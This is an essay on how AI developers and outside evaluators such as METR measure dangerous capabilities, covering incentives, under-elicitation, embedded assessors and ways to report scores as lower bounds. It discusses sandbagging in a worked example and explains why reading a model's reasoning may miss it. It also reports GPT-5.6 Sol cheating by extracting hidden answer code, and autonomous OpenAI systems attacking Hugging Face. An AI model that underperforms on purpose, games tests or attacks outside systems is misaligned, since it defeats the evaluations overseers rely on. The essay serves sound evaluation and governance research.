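In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said the model couldn't do the work, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

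METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not accept its argument. It criticised the survey's size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could automate the work completely. METR would probably have disagreed about the risk if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, but it was persuaded by what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

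By August, the dispute concerned a numerical threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. The company treats this as an early warning, since a doubling would not itself be a catastrophe.

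In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Anthropic also said it was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

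METR's own figure was close to Anthropic's private estimate, so it was mainly criticising the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

A separate study covered the period up to October. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds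 that it could help other developers move faster.

This dispute provides little direct evidence about elicitation. METR worked from Anthropic's records and from interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore did not elicit better performance from a model than Anthropic had. The two organisations differed mainly over how to describe the same evidence.

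The measure is also less sensitive to elicitation than an ordinary test score, because it depends on how fast scores rise from one model to the next. If Anthropic underestimated every model by the same amount, that rate would not change. The rate would be too low only if Anthropic underestimated its newer models by more than its older ones.

The dispute does show that a developer can describe a borderline result in a way that keeps it under a threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so Anthropic's public wording was defensible. But it was also convenient, and the private version contained a qualification that would have made it less convenient. A company that favors the lower reading when it writes up a result may also favor it when deciding whether a test needs another week. That is an inference from one case, though, and Anthropic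 itself gave its critic the evidence used against it.

A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including new versions of the thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He expects companies in general to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, a low score gives a developer less protection than its policy suggests, and a high score does it less harm.

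Outside reviewers can have motives too, as Sherman and Strang argued about crime-prevention trials. METR might get more attention for criticising a company's report than for endorsing it. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. They were therefore not looking to confirm what they already believed.

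The terms of a review can limit its independence as well. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Evaluators embedded in the company now work under different terms.

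### Developers that report danger

Several developers have announced that their own models might be dangerous, so the wish for a low score doesn't always prevail. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, although it had no definite proof. Both companies took on extra work because of uncertain evidence, but they had the safeguards ready and still released the products, so these cases don't show what a developer would do if a high score meant months of delay.

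Anthropic has also reported worse news over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". In an early November filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits for leaving out a known risk, so its incentives in a filing differ from those in a safety test. METR had also published its findings five days before the amended filing.

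The most expensive example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too good at finding security flaws for general release. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. A developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could have tested the model less thoroughly and put it on sale.

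Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating and that warnings about a powerful product are a form of marketing. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests and that its release had not led to a disaster.

Epoch AI compared the public evidence for two abilities, exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the disagreement came from testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference.

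The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But the partners were spending far more on the search than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which people had already checked heavily, including with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws than those tools.

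This matters for elicitation as well as for Anthropic's honesty. If earlier models could have found the flaws, they had been under-elicited, and part of the apparent leap came from the money and attention that Mythos Preview received. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

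The accusation of marketing matters even if it is wrong about Mythos Preview, because it reverses the incentive in the worked example. If a frightening score attracts customers or investors, skill and self-interest both raise the developer's result, as they do in a therapy trial. A higher score from the developer would then no longer prove that it was more skilled, because it could have searched harder than the outsider to get publicity.

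Whether a developer wants a high or low score probably depends on the ability being tested. Security companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and investors like a model that speeds up research, so the commercial value of high scores on those tests may offset the cost of safeguards. No legitimate customer wants a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. A developer's high score is therefore most credible as a sign of its skill when the test is in biology, and its low scores there need the most checking.

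Marketing also can't make a model solve a task that is beyond it. If an exploit works when others run it, the model was able to write it, whatever the company hoped to gain. The company is more likely to exaggerate in its claims around the score, such as how far ahead of other models this one is or how much harm its release would cause.

A decision to hold a model back is not always evidence of danger or restraint. Anthropic said in its August report that it did not plan to release a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2. Mowshowitz thought the company might consider the model too dangerous, fear that it would speed up competitors, or have specialised it for internal work.

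### A model that holds back

A third possible cause of a low score is sandbagging, in which the model itself performs below its ability. Unlike a tester's lack of skill or effort, sandbagging lowers every tester's score. Suppose the model in the worked example deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The highest score anyone could measure would fall from 80% to 60%, the developer's best-effort score from 75% to about 56%, and the outsider's score from 55% to about 41%. Comparing the developer's score with the outsider's would not reveal the sandbagging, and with a threshold of 60%, even a developer that did its best would report that the model was safe.

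Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR checked whether the model was strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how another AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote down while it worked, which helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. METR also took OpenAI's word for its answers to a checklist of questions, and those answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

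Mowshowitz distinguishes a model that consciously decides to do badly from one that isn't motivated to do well. He expects testers to catch conscious sandbagging eventually. He is less hopeful about poor motivation, which he thinks already exists to some extent. An unmotivated model may never write down a plan to fail, so a reviewer who reads its reasoning may find nothing wrong.

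## Using the developer's expertise without relying on its motives

Psychotherapy researchers already have a way to use proponents' skill without trusting their verdict. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes allegiance-controlled trials, in which the proponents of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the comparison. If the proponents on each side are equally skilled and enthusiastic, they raise both groups' results by about the same amount, so any remaining difference reflects the treatments. People who favour neither therapy can then judge how the patients did.

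### Each treatment in the hands of its own experts

*Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders*, the protocol for a pilot trial at two centres, balances the two camps by giving each therapy its own trainers, supervisors and therapists, all equally committed to their method. The two teams use equally detailed manuals and put in the same number of hours. Patients report their symptoms online, and the assessors who make the diagnoses don't know which therapy a patient is getting. But each centre has a reputation for one of the two therapies, so a better-run centre could make its own therapy look better.

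*Comparative efficacy of the Cognitive Behavioral Analysis System of Psychotherapy* is the protocol for a chronic depression trial that avoids this problem by offering both treatments at every site, with each therapist delivering only one. The investigators have a mix of allegiances. Interviewers work in a separate place and don't know which treatment each patient had. Staff remind patients at every visit not to tell the interviewers, and a second rater scores the most important interviews from video.

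These precautions don't always end the argument. The NIMH depression trial also put specialists in charge of training. *Psychotherapy of Depression*, the interpersonal psychotherapy team's grant record, describes how the team trained therapists at three sites and monitored their work with patients. Supporters of CBT still complained that the trial had delivered their therapy badly. The binge-eating trial by Wilson and colleagues, whose investigators had different allegiances, was less disputed, perhaps because its sites got similar results.

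Surgical trials have the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. In a conventional trial every surgeon performs both operations, although most know one of them much better. *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials* (Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues, 2005) calls the resulting error "differential expertise bias". Suppose operations A and B both succeed 90% of the time in expert hands and 80% otherwise, and in each group experts in A treat 70% of the patients and experts in B treat the rest. A will succeed in 87% of cases and B in 83%, though the operations are equally good.

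They surveyed surgeons in a trial of more than 1,000 patients that tested whether to widen the hollow of a broken shinbone before inserting a metal nail. The 74 who replied had performed a median of 12 operations with widening in the previous year and 2 without. Before the trial, 87% of them believed that widening was better. Surgeons in the trial also widened the bone in 40 of the 498 patients assigned to the operation without widening, but skipped widening in only 5 of the 510 assigned to have it.

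Devereaux and colleagues proposed assigning each patient at random to a surgeon who is expert in one operation and performs only that one. The surgeons still have preferences, but each performs the operation he or she prefers. The result applies only to surgeons who reach the same standard, so a surgeon who has never performed the more successful operation shouldn't switch to it immediately.

*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 expertise-based trials, most often of psychotherapy and surgical or similar procedures. The reviewers could establish in only 12 of them that whoever assessed the main outcome did not know which treatment the patient had received. The other trials may have used expert practitioners but let people with a preference for one treatment judge the results.

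The trials also had few therapists, with a median of six for one treatment and five for the other. The meta-analysis that Lundh's team cites implies that therapists' effects vary by 0.22 standard deviations. If so, chance differences between the therapists in each group would make the difference between treatments vary by about 0.13, almost as much as the average advantage of allegiant trials in Dragioti's data. Only two of the 43 trials adjusted for differences between therapists.

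### Why the method doesn't transfer directly to AI

These designs let proponents do the work that needs their skill and give other people the decisions that could bias the result. This is harder with AI models because no rival group knows a model as well as its developer does. Another AI developer has the general skill but doesn't know how its competitor trained the model, and it would benefit if the competitor had to delay a release. The competitor is also unlikely to share the model's weights.

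A dangerous-capability test usually compares one model's score with a threshold, not with a second treatment, so no opposite bias cancels the developer's. And while surgeons in an expertise-based trial want their own operations to succeed, an AI developer may be content to see its model fail. Someone other than the developer therefore has to score the test and also make sure that the developer tried to get the model to succeed.

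It helps to separate four jobs: eliciting the model's best performance, deciding when to stop, scoring the results and publishing them. The table shows who did or is due to do each job in several recent arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who elicits | Who decides when to stop | Who scores | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tests its own model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
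| METR tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR, with some of OpenAI's tools | METR, within the access OpenAI gives | METR | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| Outsiders review OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI, after hearing the reviewers | OpenAI | OpenAI, and reviewers with its approval |
| METR studies Anthropic's research speed (October 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Both, since METR reinterprets Anthropic's data | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
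| METR examines an OpenAI training run (from November 2026) | METR | METR, within the agreed access | METR | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |

### Lending an outsider the developer's tools

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied much of what an outside tester normally lacks: a version of the model without the usual restrictions, access to its raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about risk. METR's earlier connection to Codex had been rough, so a guide is an easy way to pass on some of the developer's skill. The package did not include further training of the model, which someone who stole the weights could do.

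When METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the results depended heavily on the scoring.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
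|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and the attempts are the same. A developer that let outsiders do all the elicitation but kept control of the scoring could still have chosen between very different results. None of the three rules is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task.

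METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own testing, which an outside test is supposed to check.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

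A company's right to block a report can matter even if the company never uses it. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid a dispute over the current one, and readers can't tell how many reports were never published. There is no sign that this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR openly described the cheating and the terms. But the arrangement worked because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and it could fail with another company or with OpenAI in a harder year.

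### Letting outsiders review the developer's work

Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders even with the developer's tools. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, it tried to train them up to its "High" threshold for biological or cyberattack abilities, to find out whether a malicious user could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments this large. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its work instead of repeating it.

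Over several weeks, the reviewers saw records of the models' attempts and details of the training method, and made structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the final training as a result. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

This arrangement uses the most skilled team available, and the public explanations make it harder for the developer to ignore good advice. But the developer keeps all four jobs. As in *Many Labs 5*, reviewers can improve a written plan but can't do the hands-on work. A reviewer may notice from the plan that nobody tried a promising kind of training data, but will find it much harder to tell that the team would have got further with another month, particularly if no outsider has ever run an experiment of that size.

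Reviewers could do more about that problem if the release had to wait until they agreed that further work would add little. They would need to see the score after each round of training, since a score still rising at the end is a sign that the team stopped early. A developer might object that reviewers with no release date to meet will always ask for more work. The two sides could deal with that by agreeing on a stopping rule before they see any results.

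For instance, the rule might be to continue until a week's work adds less than 5 percentage points. The team in the earlier example, which stopped at 53% after two weeks, would have to continue until the fifth week, when its score would rise only from 68% to 72%. By then it would have passed the 60% threshold. The team could still satisfy the rule early by doing very little in the second week, so the reviewers would need to check the work as well as the scores.

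Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model and try to beat the developer's score. This is an unusually good check, but it comes too late to prevent the release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It could still show whether the developer's method tends to underestimate its models, which would be useful to know before the next release.

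Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for closed models. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still hope to be invited back.

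### Assessors inside the company

A more ambitious approach is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. Anthropic's stated aim was for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would give outsiders the developer's expertise while they keep their own motives.

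Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's August review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, when the company could have stopped METR from publishing its findings.

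METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed was heavily redacted, but METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, though they still had to trust METR's reading of it.

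In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. If the evidence is also secret, other researchers can't correct the auditor's mistakes. That seems right for new and contested measurements, but for a standard test with an agreed scoring rule, a trusted auditor could confirm the score without publishing all the evidence behind it.

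OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's autonomous systems had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

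Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. It can use some of its own tools and tests, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, apart from redactions, and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could exclude the most important results, because companies often have stronger models internally than they have released. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The committee is above the company's management but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

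Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has a team of six embedded at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes statements describing the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms matter for elicitation because employees are the people most likely to know that a test ended too soon.

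NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI must either approve employees in advance or be told before Apollo has a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

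The programme also differs from most dangerous-capability tests in that its first assessments examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them. They provide little evidence of how capable a model is at its best. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this focus: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the final version reaches outside testers. But a company that has welcomed such assessors may still be under-eliciting its model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

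METR's part of the programme comes closest to giving an outsider the developer's means of elicitation. According to OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample versions of the model from different points in training, set its own priorities and repeat its elicitation experiments. The same arrangement would suit a test of dangerous abilities, if the assessors also had enough time and could train the model further.

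Evaluators who work inside a company risk capture, meaning that they come to share the company's interests. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because evaluators can't test closed models unless the company gives them access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027 on terms the two have yet to settle.

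Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models, is in a more awkward position. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Its work may well make the models safer, but it would be a mistake to count that work as an independent check on a score.

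Companies can also influence what the public learns by delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible if the finding is a security hole that others could exploit. If the finding is that the company's tests missed a dangerous ability, users of a model already on sale have a stronger claim to hear about it promptly.

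### Written standards

Arrangements negotiated with one company at a time depend heavily on goodwill, and written standards could reduce that dependence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a standard for its own staff, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Under its checklist, researchers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep the test's answers out of the material used to develop their methods. They should fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

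A checklist makes falsely low scores less likely by requiring testers to try every available technique, and prevents falsely high ones by requiring them to keep the answers separate. But AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more creative parts as evolving norms. In therapy, competence predicted adult patients' outcomes better than adherence to a manual did. Similarly, a team could follow every item on a checklist and still write mediocre prompts.

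Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them comply with the EU's AI law, agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They also agree to match the skill of the misusers relevant to the risk. This is the right standard, but it is hard to enforce because the state of the art keeps moving, and the companies often know it better than the officials who would have to judge whether they had met it.

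The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
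| 2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | Examine it fully and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels would let an evaluator state briefly how thoroughly it could have tested the model. A low score from level 1 would then count for less than the same score from level 3. The levels also correspond roughly to different misusers. Level 1, with refusals switched off, resembles the access of a customer who has got past the safeguards, and level 3 resembles that of someone who has stolen the weights.

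However, choosing a level by the size of the jump in ability is circular, since nobody knows how big it is until someone has tested the model well. A developer that under-elicits its new model will see a small improvement and conclude that level 1 is enough, and the outsiders at level 1 will probably agree. It would be safer to base the level on something the developer can't lower by cutting its tests short, such as how much computing power went into training, or to give at least one team level 3 access for every major release.

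Charnock and colleagues also treat time as part of access. They note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments run for more than 20 working days. In the example of the rising score, a week's work would have reached 40%, below the threshold, and four weeks' work would have reached 68%, above it.

Evaluators with more access could leak trade secrets or carry know-how from one company to another. The developer also needs staff to supervise them, and a longer evaluation may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and one staff member to coordinate the visit. That is plausible for a company with a large security team. A small developer would find it harder, and might reasonably ask for less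 demanding arrangements if its models are well behind the leaders'.

### Reporting a score as a lower bound

Even without outside help, a developer can make its own score much more informative by treating it as a lower bound on what the model can do and disclosing how hard it tried to raise it. Readers would need to know which version of the model was tested, what tools and how many attempts it had, how much staff time and computing power the developer used, and how cheating and broken runs were scored. The developer should also report whether the score was still rising when the work stopped.

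The last item may be the most useful. Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 53%, which sounds fairly safe against a threshold of 60%. If it also reports that the score began at 20% and rose to 40% after one week and 53% after two, readers can see that the second week's gain was about two-thirds of the first. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would add another 27 points and take the score to 80%. Real scores rise less smoothly, so the exact figure is unreliable, but readers can see from the series that the score could pass the threshold, which they couldn't see from the single number. In biology, a company could publish such a series but withhold the prompts, which might help someone misuse the model.

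Since later testers may get higher scores, it also makes sense to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so the safety margin might have to be large. A fixed margin would treat careful and careless developers alike, so a better rule would allow a smaller margin after more thorough testing.

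Suppose a developer must add 25 points to a model's score after a brief test and 10 after a thorough one, and must introduce safeguards if the total reaches 60. The table shows three models.

| Model | Score after a brief test | Total with margin | Score after a thorough test | Total with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 60 | 45 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| C | 30 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

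With model A, thorough testing lets the developer avoid the safeguards, so it has a reason to keep working. With model B, the developer needs the safeguards either way and gains nothing by stopping early. The developer still benefits from stopping early only with model C, because further work raises the model's score by 25 points and reduces the margin by only 15. The margins therefore have to reflect how much extra work usually adds to a score. Someone could estimate that by comparing developers' first published scores with the best that anyone later got from the same models on the same tests.

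The developer shouldn't make that estimate alone, since it has an interest in a small margin. Outsiders have interests too. A team has more to announce if it gets 75% from a model whose developer got 50% than if it only matches the developer. XBOW, for example, sells the system that it credits with getting more out of GPT-5. An outsider might try ten set-ups and publish only the one that scored highest by luck, or give the model a hint that no novice would think of. Outsiders' enthusiasm helps them find what a developer missed, but a third party should rerun their best set-up on fresh tasks and score it before anyone raises the lower bound.
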